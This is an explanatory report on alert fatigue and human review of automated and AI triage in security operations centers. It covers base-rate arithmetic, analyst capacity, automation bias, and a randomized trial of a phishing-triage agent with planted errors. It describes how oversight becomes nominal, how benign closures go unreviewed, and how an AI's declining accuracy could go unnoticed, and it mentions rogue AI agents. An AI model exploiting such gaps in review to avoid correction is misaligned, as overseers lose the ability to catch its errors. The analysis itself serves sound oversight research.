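# Alert fatigue and human oversight of automated defense in security operations centers

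## How security operations centers handle alerts and where people approve decisions

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. Security tools send the team alerts, which are notices that some activity may be an attack. The tools commonly produce more alerts than analysts can examine, and most are about harmless activity. Long exposure to these alerts causes alert fatigue, a decline in analysts' attention and response. SOCs have therefore automated much of the work of judging alerts and some of the work of responding. Defensive AI is AI that judges alerts, investigates them or responds to attacks on a defender's behalf. People usually still oversee it formally, but whether they check its work is harder to establish. The answer would matter more if organizations faced constant attacks from rogue agents,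 which are AI agents that act outside the control of any responsible person or organization.

There are thousands of SOCs, and no two are organized in quite the same way, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from MITRE, a US non-profit research organization. A small business may give the job to someone with other duties, a government body may run several centers under a coordinating one, and organizations of any size can hire an outside provider. Even so, alerts go through much the same steps in most SOCs.

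### One alert, from sign-in to closure

Suppose an employee signs in to a company account from Chicago at six on Monday evening. At eleven on Tuesday morning, Lisbon time, someone signs in from Lisbon with the same password. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, so both sign-ins are events. It defines an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardizes information or systems, or that violates law or security policy. The SOC has to work out whether the second sign-in is an incident.

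Automated detections filter sign-ins before analysts see them, so the engineers who choose the settings decide which sign-ins never reach the queue. Microsoft's "atypical travel" detection compares the time between two distant sign-ins with the time a traveler would need, and takes the user's past behavior into account. It ignores obvious false alarms, such as those caused by VPNs (services that make a connection appear to come from somewhere else) or by places that colleagues use regularly. For each new user, it needs a learning period of 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. Elastic's rule for the same kind of event, *M365 Identity Login from Atypical Travel Location*, runs every five minutes, assigns medium severity and raises at most 100 alerts per run.

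The alert and the records behind it go to the security information and event management platform, or SIEM. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes a SIEM as a system that collects, centralizes and analyzes logs from across a network. Different products give the same field different names, and someone has to reconcile the time zones. In local time, the two sign-ins appear to be seventeen hours apart instead of eleven. The SIEM also misses activity from any log source that nobody connected. In the Centre's example, an organization connects ten of its twelve directory servers and sees nothing of what happens on the other two.

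The alert passes from the SIEM to triage, a quick first examination. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes triage as the job of tier 1 analysts, often junior, who either close the alert or escalate it. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes three higher tiers. Tier 2 analysts investigate escalated cases in depth and repair the damage. Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and hunt for threats before an alert points to them, and tier 4 manages the center.

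Investigating the Lisbon sign-in mostly means looking things up. The account-takeover procedure in *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate alerts, has thirteen steps. The early ones retrieve the user's profile and security groups, which show how much an intruder could reach, and then up to 200 sign-in records from the two days on either side of the alert. Further lookups check each internet address's reputation and location, whether it belongs to a VPN, and whether it appears in lists of known threats. Microsoft's *How To* guide to investigating risk adds questions about the device and the application. It also suggests asking the employee directly, but warns that an intruder may also control the employee's email or chat.

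The analyst phones the employee, who answers in Chicago. Someone else has the password, so the SOC moves to containment, the steps that stop an incident from spreading. In this case, the SOC either resets the password, which also ends the user's current sessions, or blocks the account. SOCs prepare such sequences in advance as playbooks, one for each kind of alert, and people, software or both carry them out. Software that connects security tools and runs playbooks is called SOAR, for security orchestration, automation and response. In a sample playbook from Microsoft, the software opens a ticket, notifies the analysts' chat channel and emails the incident's details to senior administrators with two buttons, Block and Ignore. It then waits for a response. Clicking Block disables the account and blocks the IP address at the firewall, while clicking Ignore closes the incident and the ticket.

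### Verdicts and actions

Those two buttons combine two decisions that a person could check separately. One is the verdict, whether the alert is malicious or benign. The other is the action, whether the SOC should disable this account. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) similarly argues that an automated workflow must distinguish between classifying an alert, approving a response, and executing it.

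A correct verdict can lead to a bad action. If the intruder's address belongs to a hotel, blocking it at the firewall also cuts off every other guest who uses the company's services. An action can also come before a verdict, as in Microsoft's guide, which recommends containing the risk, preferably by having users reset their own passwords, before deciding whether the sign-in was compromised or safe. An administrator might approve a reset as an easy precaution without any opinion on whether an attack took place. The record of that approval would look the same as one made after an hour of investigation.

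Closing an alert as benign is a decision, though it is easy to overlook because no account is disabled and nobody complains. If the Lisbon sign-in was an attack, closing the alert leaves the intruder inside while the SOC turns to something else. It can also affect later alerts. When an administrator confirms a sign-in as safe, Microsoft's service should stop treating similar sign-ins as risky, so a mistaken confirmation may also hide the next intrusion.

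Software makes some of these closures without human help. The same service can clear a sign-in and leave the note "AI confirmed sign-in safe". In *Incidents in Microsoft Sentinel Auto-Closing Without Automation Rules*, a Microsoft forum post, Mariano (2024) asked why incidents about unfamiliar sign-ins kept closing. A moderator replied that they close as "suspicious but expected" when the service dismisses the user's risk after the user completes a step such as an extra authentication check. *Investigation, Alert, and Incident Selections* (2025) lists the closing reasons used at Expel, a company that runs security operations for customers. One entry covers alerts that close automatically, without any judgment about the alert itself, because their investigation has reached its maximum number of alerts.

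Analysts never open some alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) measures these with an uninvestigated rate, the number of alerts that receive no decision divided by the number that arrive. An unopened alert is recorded differently from one closed as benign, but if the intrusion is real, neither leads to a response.

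### False positives, false negatives and benign triggers

A false positive is an alert or malicious verdict on harmless activity. Expel gives the example of a login flagged as coming from outside the United States when the address was in Kentucky. The rule did not do what its writer intended, and someone should fix it.

A false negative is an attack that raises no alert or receives a benign verdict. For example, the intruder may raise no alert by connecting through a VPN that the travel detection ignores, or a hurried analyst may dismiss the alert because they assume the employee is on holiday.

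A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has an acceptable explanation in that organization. For example, a rule may flag an unusual sign-in from Lisbon by an employee who flew there overnight for a conference. The rule does not need fixing.

Vendors define these categories differently, so published counts are hard to compare. Microsoft advises administrators who can confirm such a trip to mark the sign-in as safe, its label for a false positive. It has a separate label for detections of real but harmless activity, such as a known penetration test, an attack the organization commissioned. Under Expel's definitions, the conference trip would more naturally count as benign. A high false-positive figure may therefore include many alerts that worked as intended.

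### What happens if nobody looks

Arrangements for oversight are easiest to tell apart by asking what becomes of the Lisbon sign-in if nobody looks at it.

With a human in the loop, the action waits until a person approves it. If no one answers, the account stays open and an intruder can keep using it. Splunk's *Require user input using the Prompt block* describes how this works in one SOAR product. The playbook pauses for a required answer, and its designer sets a response time in minutes, after which the approver can no longer respond.

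Under post hoc review, the software disables the account immediately, and a person may inspect or undo the action later. If no one undoes it, the account stays disabled, and an employee who really is in Lisbon cannot work.

Under full automation, nobody is assigned to review the system's decisions. People discover mistakes only in other ways, such as when a locked-out employee calls the help desk. A real attack wrongly marked benign prompts no such call. If a policy requires review after the fact but nobody does it, the process is fully automated in practice.

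Real systems mix these arrangements. Microsoft supplies one ready-made playbook that blocks a user and another that does so after a rejection is sent by email, so the arrangement can depend on which template an engineer picks or, as later product changes show, on a default setting. A Palo Alto Networks playbook can end a user's active sessions automatically, but an analyst decides whether to disable the account. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a finer scale, with five levels of autonomy from manual to fully autonomous.

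A SOC can also oversee verdicts differently from actions. It might require a person to approve disabling any account but let software close every alert it judges benign. The SOC could truthfully report a human in the loop, yet nobody would review false negatives, because a benign verdict proposes no action to approve.

### Conditions for a substantive review

A person placed at one of these points may still not check anything. A substantive review requires time, information, independent judgment and the power to change the outcome. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, sets out very similar requirements for people who review AI decisions. Reviewers should have a manageable caseload and enough time for it, suitable training and qualifications, independence, and the authority to challenge the result. The guidance was written for privacy law, but its requirements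 apply to a SOC with little change.

The administrator needs enough time to open the sign-in logs and phone the employee, for this alert and for the others in the queue. The administrator also needs to see the evidence itself and know how to interpret it. Someone who sees only the software's summary ("unusual location, suspicious address") can judge whether it is consistent, but not whether it is true.

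Independent judgment depends on both an analyst's state of mind and how the organization is set up. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated judgment without enough independent checking, weakens it. Analysts will also disagree less often if they face negative consequences each time they do. The ICO therefore wants reviewers' independence written into job descriptions and reporting lines.

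To change an outcome, a reviewer first needs formal authority, which MITRE recommends that executives grant to the SOC in a signed charter. The reviewer also needs to act in time. A reviewer can still restore an account hours later, but cannot retrieve files that an intruder has already copied.

Oversight that lacks any of these conditions, however well it meets the others, is nominal, meaning it exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome. The familiar form is rubber-stamping, in which a reviewer approves automated verdicts or actions without examining the evidence. The law firm Stevens & Bolton, summarizing the ICO's updated guidance, notes that this does not count as meaningful human involvement. Oversight is also nominal when a conscientious analyst reads every log but has no authority to reverse anything.

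### How nominal oversight would appear in data

The ICO tells organizations to log each case in which a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. A SOC can use this log to calculate an override rate, the share of the software's verdicts or proposed actions that reviewers reverse. A rate near zero is a warning sign, but it can also mean the software is rarely wrong. For example, if reviewers correctly reverse 20 of 10,000 verdicts, the override rate is 0.2 percent whether the software made 20 errors and reviewers caught them all, or it made 100 and they missed 80. Someone therefore has to re-examine a random sample of verdicts, including alerts the software closed as benign, to estimate how often it is wrong.

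Time per review is easier to collect. An analyst who approves an action four seconds after opening the ticket cannot have read several days of sign-in records, although some cases are obvious enough not to need that. A long review time is weaker evidence of careful reading, because the ticket may have been open while the analyst did something else. Managers who set targets for either number may also change the behavior they are measuring. MITRE warns that the wrong measures can encourage harmful practices, and rewarding fast closure could plausibly do so.

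Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, in which an organization gives reviewers misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful. A SOC could stage the Lisbon intrusion, attach a benign verdict and see whether anyone objects. Because the testers know the right answer, they can measure how many errors reviewers catch without first estimating how accurate the software is. The planted errors have to resemble the software's real mistakes and arrive unannounced. There also have to be enough of them, since catching two out of three shows very little about a reviewer. Testers also need to track what happens after each objection, because a reviewer may report an error and the alert may still stay closed.

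## Why review weakens as alert volume grows

Reviewers could miss planted errors even if they are diligent and well trained. Most alerts concern harmless activity, so checking them rarely turns anything up. There may also be more alerts than anyone has time to read. And once people have worked with a system long enough to decide whether to believe it or ignore it, they may check it less. These explanations overlap in practice, but each implies a different way to restore reviewers' attention: fewer false alarms, more time, or some reason to doubt a system that is usually right.

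### Base rates

Attacks are so rare compared with ordinary activity that even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for a hypothetical site with a few dozen computers and about as many users. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. The base rate, or the proportion of records that are hostile, is then 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000.

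Bayes' rule gives the probability that an event is hostile once it has raised an alert:

P(hostile | alert) = P(hostile) × P(alert | hostile) ÷ (P(hostile) × P(alert | hostile) + P(harmless) × P(alert | harmless))

The part before the division sign is the share of all events that are hostile and raise an alert. The part after it is the share of all events that raise an alert for any reason. Suppose the detector catches 90 percent of hostile events and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of harmless ones. Then

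P(hostile | alert) = (0.00002 × 0.9) ÷ (0.00002 × 0.9 + 0.99998 × 0.001) ≈ 0.018

Out of five million events, 100 are hostile. The detector flags 90 of them, along with about 5,000 harmless events. An analyst who opens all of the roughly 5,090 alerts finds 90 attacks, so only about 1.8 percent of the alerts are real.

So 98 percent of a detector's alerts can be false even if its false alarm rate is 0.1 percent. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.1 percent rate while analysts spend most of their reviews on false alerts. The count of 5,000 includes benign triggers, because an alert about a conference trip takes an analyst's time even if the rule worked as intended.

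Detecting more attacks barely changes the share of alerts that are real. Even if the detector caught all 100 hostile events, that share would be just under 2 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would raise it to about 15 percent, and for half of the alerts to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 1.8 in 100,000. Axelsson set a target of 1 in 100,000 and found that several detectors in published tests of the time had rates ten to a thousand times higher. Those detectors are long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events. Engineers can usually reduce false alarms by making a rule stricter, but the stricter rule will miss more attacks.

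The same calculation makes the absence of an alert look very reliable. The detector misses 10 hostile events among the nearly five million that raise no alert, or about 1 in 500,000. Someone checking those five million events for false negatives would almost never find one.

Axelsson doubted that attacks would grow faster than the volume of log data. If they did, a larger share of alerts would be real. With a hundred times as many hostile events among the five million, the detector would produce 9,000 real alerts and just under 5,000 false ones, raising that share to about 64 percent. Analysts would also have nearly three times as many alerts to examine.

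Axelsson believed that a security officer would quickly learn to ignore all alarms if only a small share were real, even at a site with few enough alarms to investigate every one. If that is right, hiring more officers would not help much. But Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of plant and ship operators. Those studies suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

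The 1.8 percent also depends on what counts as an event. Axelsson acknowledged that the figures for intrusions were assumptions and that a more detailed study would use different units for different kinds of attack. Analysts do not see all alerts as equally likely to be real. A sign-in from a known criminal server looks more suspicious than one from an unusual city.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) argues that researchers should analyze false positives as deeply as true positives. This could help engineers repair bad rules, but analysts in a working SOC may not have time for it.

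### Capacity

Suppose three analysts each spend five minutes per alert. In eight hours without a break, each can review 96 alerts, for a total of 288. If 3,000 alerts arrive in that time, the analysts review fewer than 10 percent and leave 2,712 unreviewed. Reviewing all 3,000 would take 32 analysts. If the same number arrives every day and nobody discards any, the backlog passes 13,000 by the end of the fifth day.

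The three could instead spend equal time on every alert, about 29 seconds each. That isn't enough time to phone the employee in Chicago, but the SOC could still report that a person had reviewed every alert.

The number of real attacks analysts find depends on which alerts they open. At the rate in Axelsson's example, about 53 of the 3,000 alerts are real. Analysts who opened 288 at random would find about five of them. If the software ranked the alerts well and analysts opened the top 288, they might find nearly all 53. They would then depend on the ranking, because no one would examine an attack near the bottom of the list.

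Delays begin before alerts exceed the team's capacity, because alerts come in bursts. In a textbook queueing model, one analyst handles alerts that arrive at random, and handling times vary randomly around an average of five minutes. If the analyst is busy half the time, an alert waits five minutes on average before anyone opens it. At 90 percent busy the wait is 45 minutes, and at 99 percent it is more than eight hours. A manager who tries to keep analysts from sitting idle may therefore create long waits even if the average workload stays within the team's capacity. An approval request with a time limit could expire while it waited.

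If limited capacity were the only problem, analysts would neglect some alerts on busy shifts even if every alert were real, but would examine alerts properly on slow shifts. The officer Axelsson describes, discouraged by false alarms, would ignore alarms even on slow shifts. A SOC could partly separate the effects of capacity and discouragement by comparing how its analysts treat the same kind of alert on busy and slow shifts.

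### Ignoring and deferring

People may stop checking a system that is usually right, and neither a shortage of time nor a flood of false alarms explains why. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), reviewing research on how people use automation, distinguish misuse, or relying on a system too much, from disuse, or neglecting it. Misuse can lead people to monitor a system poorly or make biased decisions. They find that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, often because nobody considered the base rate when balancing false alarms against missed events.

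*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too little and too much. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

In a SOC, ignoring alerts and trusting the software's verdicts can lead to the same action. If the software labels a sign-in from Lisbon benign, an analyst with either habit will leave the alert closed. If it labels the sign-in malicious, the analyst who ignores such alerts will do nothing, while the one who trusts the software will disable the account. Records of benign verdicts alone would not show which habit an analyst had.

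*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why good automation makes people poor monitors. It is mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left operators to watch the automation and take over if it failed. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display that rarely changes. Plants sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring analysts to type a reason for closing each alert could fail in the same way.

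Operators who rarely step in lose the skill to do so. They also need to know what the process is currently doing, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to find out. An analyst who gets an approval request in the middle of other work has had no such preparation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

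Bainbridge's most serious objection was that organizations install automation because it does the job better than a person, then give a person the "impossible task" of confirming that it is working. If a computer decides faster and considers more factors, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

That objection goes too far for some SOC work. The analyst can ask the employee in Chicago whether the Lisbon sign-in was legitimate, without retracing the software's reasoning. The objection is stronger when no such check exists or when the software has to act within seconds. Bainbridge proposed instead that the computer use methods and work at a pace that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. That could give a fast intruder time to do more damage.

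A heavy workload can make analysts defer more to the software. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An analyst with a ticket to write and a manager on the phone has a reason to accept the software's answer. More time might help, but it probably would not be enough on its own, given Bainbridge's argument about vigilance.

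The pattern continues with newer AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, documents automation bias in highly automated tasks and in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. In one randomized experiment it describes, 2,784 participants annotated material with the help of suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favorably. In another study, clinicians' ability to detect tumors without AI support had dropped by 6 percent three months after they began using it, which fits Bainbridge's worry about skill.

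Bengio and colleagues add that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The studies indicate that deference is likely in SOCs, but they don't show how often it happens there. Experiments with security analysts are a better guide to its frequency.

Better AI triage could therefore replace one failure with another. Suppose the SOC with 3,000 daily alerts adds an AI that flags 95 percent of the real attacks and 2 percent of the harmless alerts. The three analysts would then receive about 109 alerts a day, of which 50 are real, and they could open all of them.

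The AI closes the other 2,891 alerts, and about three of them are real attacks. An analyst checking closed alerts at random would have to open about 1,100 to find one. The team has time for 179 extra alerts a day, so it would find a mistake about once every six days. In that time the AI would have closed about 16 real attacks. After long runs of correct verdicts, many analysts would reasonably conclude that checking was a waste of time.

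This SOC is still much safer than it was when analysts opened 288 alerts at random, because deferring to the AI misses about three attacks a day instead of about 48. But the AI could get worse without anyone noticing. If it began to recognize only half of the real attacks, perhaps because intruders had changed their methods, it would close the alerts for about 27 attacks a day. More than 99 percent of the alerts it closed would still be harmless. The analysts would receive about 85 alerts a day instead of 109, and they could easily attribute the drop to a quiet week.

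### When ignoring alerts is reasonable

Opening one alert leaves less time for others, so it makes sense for analysts to ignore some. At the rate in Axelsson's example, finding one real attack means opening about 57 alerts, which takes 4.7 hours at about five minutes each. If an analyst's time costs $50 an hour, finding that attack costs roughly $240, less than most intrusions would. If only 1 in 100,000 alerts of another kind were real, finding one would take more than 8,300 hours and cost about $417,000. Unless those attacks were very damaging, the SOC would do better to spend the time elsewhere.

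*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports experiments on how people decide whether to respond to an alarm. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system flagged containers of faulty product. Between 10 and 90 percent of the alarms were real, depending on the group, and the students could not check any of them. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were real, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90 percent of the alarms.

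The experiment deducted the same number of points for a missed fault as for a false alarm, so when most alarms were false, a student who could not tell which were real scored best by ignoring them all. This also left more time for the arithmetic. Manzey and colleagues considered this strategy rational, "albeit not with respect to safety". An SOC, however, usually loses far more by ignoring a real intrusion than by investigating a harmless sign-in.

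A second experiment let 80 students check each alarm. The check gave a definitive answer but took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. Students now ignored very few alarms. Even when 90 percent of the alarms were false, they checked almost all of them and made the right decision 98 percent of the time. This counts against Axelsson's expectation that people would give up on such a system. But checking left less time for the arithmetic, and students in the groups with mostly unreliable alarms completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

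The students did worse with the most reliable alarms. When 90 percent of the alarms were real, they often acted without checking, and only 87 percent of their decisions were correct. In this small example, trusting the alarms too much did more harm than distrusting them, although the usual mistake was to rework a good container. Exhaustion had little to do with it, because the main part of the experiment lasted less than half an hour.

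In a third experiment, making the check take about 14 seconds did not change the pattern much, but the extra workload in a fourth did affect it. In a SOC, a check can take minutes, may be inconclusive, and competes with hundreds of others for analysts' time. The experiments suggest that false alarms are most harmful when people cannot easily find out which ones are false. They provide little evidence about what happens after months of the same alerts.

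Leaving many alerts unopened is therefore weak evidence that oversight has failed. If a SOC leaves 90 percent of its alerts unopened, its analysts may be exhausted, or it may have studied those alerts and concluded they weren't worth the time. To tell which, it would help to know who made the decision, what evidence they had about how often such alerts are real, and whether they considered the consequences of being wrong.

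The evidence also goes out of date, because attackers can choose which alerts they set off. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should try to get past an electronic alarm during a building's normal operation, when guards are more used to false alarms. Likewise, an intruder who learns that a SOC ignores atypical-travel alerts could sign in from anywhere. The old estimate of 1 in 100,000 would be wrong, and the SOC would find out only if someone had kept opening a few of those alerts.

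## Controlled experiments on analysts and automated verdicts

Manzey and colleagues had students run a simulated chemical plant with an alarm system that only flagged containers. An analyst who reviews an AI's verdicts may have years of experience and often gets a written justification with each verdict. Few researchers have tested such analysts directly. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, searched for research on how SOC staff explain their decisions and found 55 papers with user studies. Interviews were the basis of 34 and practical exercises of seven. Only 14 of the 55 made clear that all their participants were SOC professionals.

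One randomized trial comes close to the planted-error test described earlier.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an AI agent that judges emails employees reported as suspicious. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. The participants were 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft. Each classified a queue of 25 emails as malicious or non-malicious and could not go back to change an answer. For every email, they could open a folder with screenshots, the message text, a list of links and safe copies of any attachments.

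The trial assigned the analysts to three groups at random. The 52 in the control group got their emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the "Aware" group saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read a short justification. Their queue began with the emails the agent had labeled malicious. The 59 in the "Blind" group got the same order as the Aware group but saw no verdicts and did not know that an AI had arranged the queue.

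The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes to study how analysts respond to them. To create a false negative, the researchers changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to non-malicious and attached the justification from a similar but harmless email. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 got the justification for a real Microsoft 365 message. They created false positives in much the same way, and checked that no detail of the borrowed text obviously contradicted the email.

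In each queue, five emails carried a malicious verdict and 20 carried a benign verdict. One verdict of each kind was a planted error. Bono told the Aware group that about 80 percent of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95 percent of its benign verdicts were correct, which matched the queue exactly.

The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its column shows how often analysts reached that answer without help.

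| The agent's verdict | Control group agreed | Aware group agreed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 82% | 88% | 6 points |
| Malicious, planted error | 48% | 54% | 6 points |
| Benign, correct | 65% | 86% | 21 points |
| Benign, planted error | 17% | 46% | 29 points |

The share of analysts who judged the mislabeled attack harmless rose from 17 percent when they worked alone to 46 percent when they could see the agent's benign verdict. A simple calculation from these percentages gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 46 percentage points for the difference, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain.

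Some of the difference could come from the order of the emails. Aware analysts always saw the mislabeled attack among the last 20 emails, after five that the agent had labeled malicious, while Control analysts could see it at any point. Someone who has already dealt with five suspicious emails may be tired, or may assume that the remaining ones are less dangerous. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without verdicts, so its results would show how much the order matters, but Bono does not report how that group did on the planted errors.

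### Whether analysts rubber-stamped malicious verdicts

Bono concludes that analysts were not rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts, which is right in the strict sense of the term. An analyst who approved every malicious verdict unread would have missed every planted false positive, but the Aware group rejected 46 percent of them. These emails were also hard to classify, since even the control group called 48 percent of them malicious.

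But the trial does not rule out that the malicious verdicts influenced analysts. Each analyst saw only one planted false positive, so the trial compares about 30 mistakes among 56 people with 25 among 52. The 6-point difference has a 95 percent interval of roughly -13 to +25 points. The malicious verdicts may have made analysts somewhat more careful or misled them almost as much as the benign verdicts did.

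It isn't certain that analysts treated the two kinds of verdict differently. A wrong benign verdict had an effect 23 points larger than a wrong malicious one did, but the interval for that difference runs from about -2 to +48, assuming the two kinds of mistake are independent. The most likely reading of the data is that analysts were reluctant to question benign verdicts in particular, but a larger trial could overturn it.

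Analysts' agreement with the agent's malicious verdicts rose by 6 points whether the verdicts were right or wrong, and their agreement with its benign verdicts rose slightly more when those were wrong. Analysts seem to have leaned toward whatever answer they saw. Bono also writes that they used the agent's insights to guide their own investigation, but in that case agreement should have risen more when the agent was right.

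The other evidence against rubber-stamping is that Aware analysts spent longer on each malicious email, an average of 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9 in the control group. (The paper labels these figures as seconds, but nobody could open and judge 25 emails in under a minute.) However, most of the Aware group's malicious emails came at the start of the queue, when people were still learning the task, while the control group's were scattered throughout. Aware analysts may therefore have spent some of the extra time getting used to the folders. Here again, the Blind group's times would help to check this.

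### Whether people should review benign verdicts

Aware analysts agreed with benign verdicts so often that Bono recommends SOCs stop asking people to review them. Bono argues that analysts will probably agree with the agent anyway, so the review takes a lot of time and adds little protection. Under the proposed protocol, which Bono calls "resolve-benign", the agent closes every email it judges harmless, and analysts see only those it judges malicious. Microsoft's product already worked this way, but the Aware group reviewed both kinds of email so that Bono could compare the two arrangements.

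The same figures can also support an argument against resolve-benign. Aware analysts caught 54 percent of the attacks that the agent had called benign, whereas resolve-benign would have missed all of them. Analysts would find about 81 percent of the attacks in the queue if they reviewed all of it with the agent's help, compared with about 70 percent if they reviewed only the malicious verdicts.

At the speeds Bono measured, an Aware analyst would spend about 37 minutes on the 20 emails with benign verdicts and find an average of 0.54 extra attacks, or one for every 70 minutes of work. The emails with malicious verdicts would yield an attack about every four minutes. If an analyst's time costs $50 an hour, each extra attack costs a little under $60 to find, which is cheap if the attack would have succeeded.

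Reviewing benign verdicts also introduced mistakes. Aware analysts called 14 percent of the correctly cleared emails malicious, or about 2.7 false alarms per queue. On these numbers, the review does more good than harm only if missing an attack is at least five times as harmful as raising a false alarm, before counting the analysts' time. Bono's scoring gave four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one. By that standard, dropping the review is the right choice. But many SOCs would weight missed attacks far more heavily, because a false alarm usually means someone loses a few minutes and an email is delayed, while one stolen password can let an intruder into the whole network.

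The review of malicious verdicts, which resolve-benign keeps, did even worse. Aware analysts corrected an average of 0.46 false positives per queue, but they also cleared 0.48 real attacks that the agent had caught. Acting on all five malicious verdicts without review would have stopped more attacks, with about one more false alarm in every two queues. In this trial, a person's approval did not make the agent's malicious verdicts more reliable. That may not hold for human review in general, because the analysts were outsiders with only a folder of files, while a company's own staff could ask the recipient whether they were expecting the message.

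The payment scheme may have encouraged analysts to defer to the agent. Bono ranked them by a combination of speed and accuracy and paid between $35 and $85, with the most going to the top tenth. Accepting every verdict would have scored 35 points out of 40, while the published rates imply averages of about 33 for the Aware group and 29 for the control group. So deferring to the agent scored better than checking its work and was much faster, although Bono paid less for submissions that were not in good faith. Analysts in a SOC with targets for closing tickets may face similar incentives, but they would have more reason to check verdicts if they could lose their jobs over a missed attack.

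A SOC that adopts resolve-benign would have to sample the closed emails to notice if the agent began missing more attacks.

### Where the productivity gains came from

Bono reports that analysts using the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. That figure assumes an agent that makes no mistakes, the original mix of emails (about 12 percent malicious) and resolve-benign. With the planted errors and the mix that analysts actually saw, which was 20 percent malicious, they found 3.1 times as many. In both cases, Bono attributes 83 percent of the gain to resolve-benign and 17 percent to the agent's verdicts and justifications. Analysts became more productive mainly because they had fewer emails to read, so a SOC that kept reviewing benign verdicts would lose much of the benefit.

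The agent reduced false alarms, even with the planted errors. Of the emails that analysts called malicious, 42 percent were malicious in the control group, compared with 88 percent under resolve-benign.

Bono also concludes that the gains did not reduce protection, but the evidence for this is weaker. With the planted errors, analysts found 79 percent of attacks in the control group and 70 percent under resolve-benign. After Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the difference shrank to 4 points and was not statistically significant. But the published result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8. Bono had set out to test whether detection would stay close to the manual result, such as within 3 points either side, but the trial was too small to show this.

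The trial also drew its planted false positives from only five emails and its planted false negatives from only ten. Bono excluded 13 responses that scored below 40 percent, but says this did not affect the qualitative results. The finding that the agent's mistakes misled analysts is more credible because Microsoft published it despite having an interest in a favorable outcome for its own agent.

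### When attacks are rare

One in 20 of the benign verdicts in Microsoft's trial missed an attack. A good triage system would miss far fewer; in the earlier example of AI triage, about one closed alert in a thousand was a real attack. Three older experiments suggest how people's performance changes as real threats become rarer, although none of them involved AI verdicts.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) used alerts much like the one about the Lisbon sign-in. Each alert showed logins from two distant cities, such as logins from Seattle and Moscow made less than two hours apart, along with the number of failed logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user had a VPN. Participants, mostly students at a US university, decided whether to escalate each alert to a senior analyst, using a playbook that gave typical travel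 times and other guidance. Half of the 50 alerts were false for one group of 25 people, and 86 percent (43 of 50) were false for another group of 26. No participant knew the false alarm rate in advance or found out whether their answers were right.

The group with more false alarms took about 40 percent longer, with a median of 18.8 minutes against 13.4. Its precision, the share of escalated alerts that were real, was also much lower, with a median of 33 percent against 80 percent. Most of the difference in precision is the base-rate effect again rather than worse judgment. Someone who escalates 80 percent of real alerts and 20 percent of false ones will have a precision of 80 percent if half the alerts are real, but only 39 percent if seven of the 50 are.

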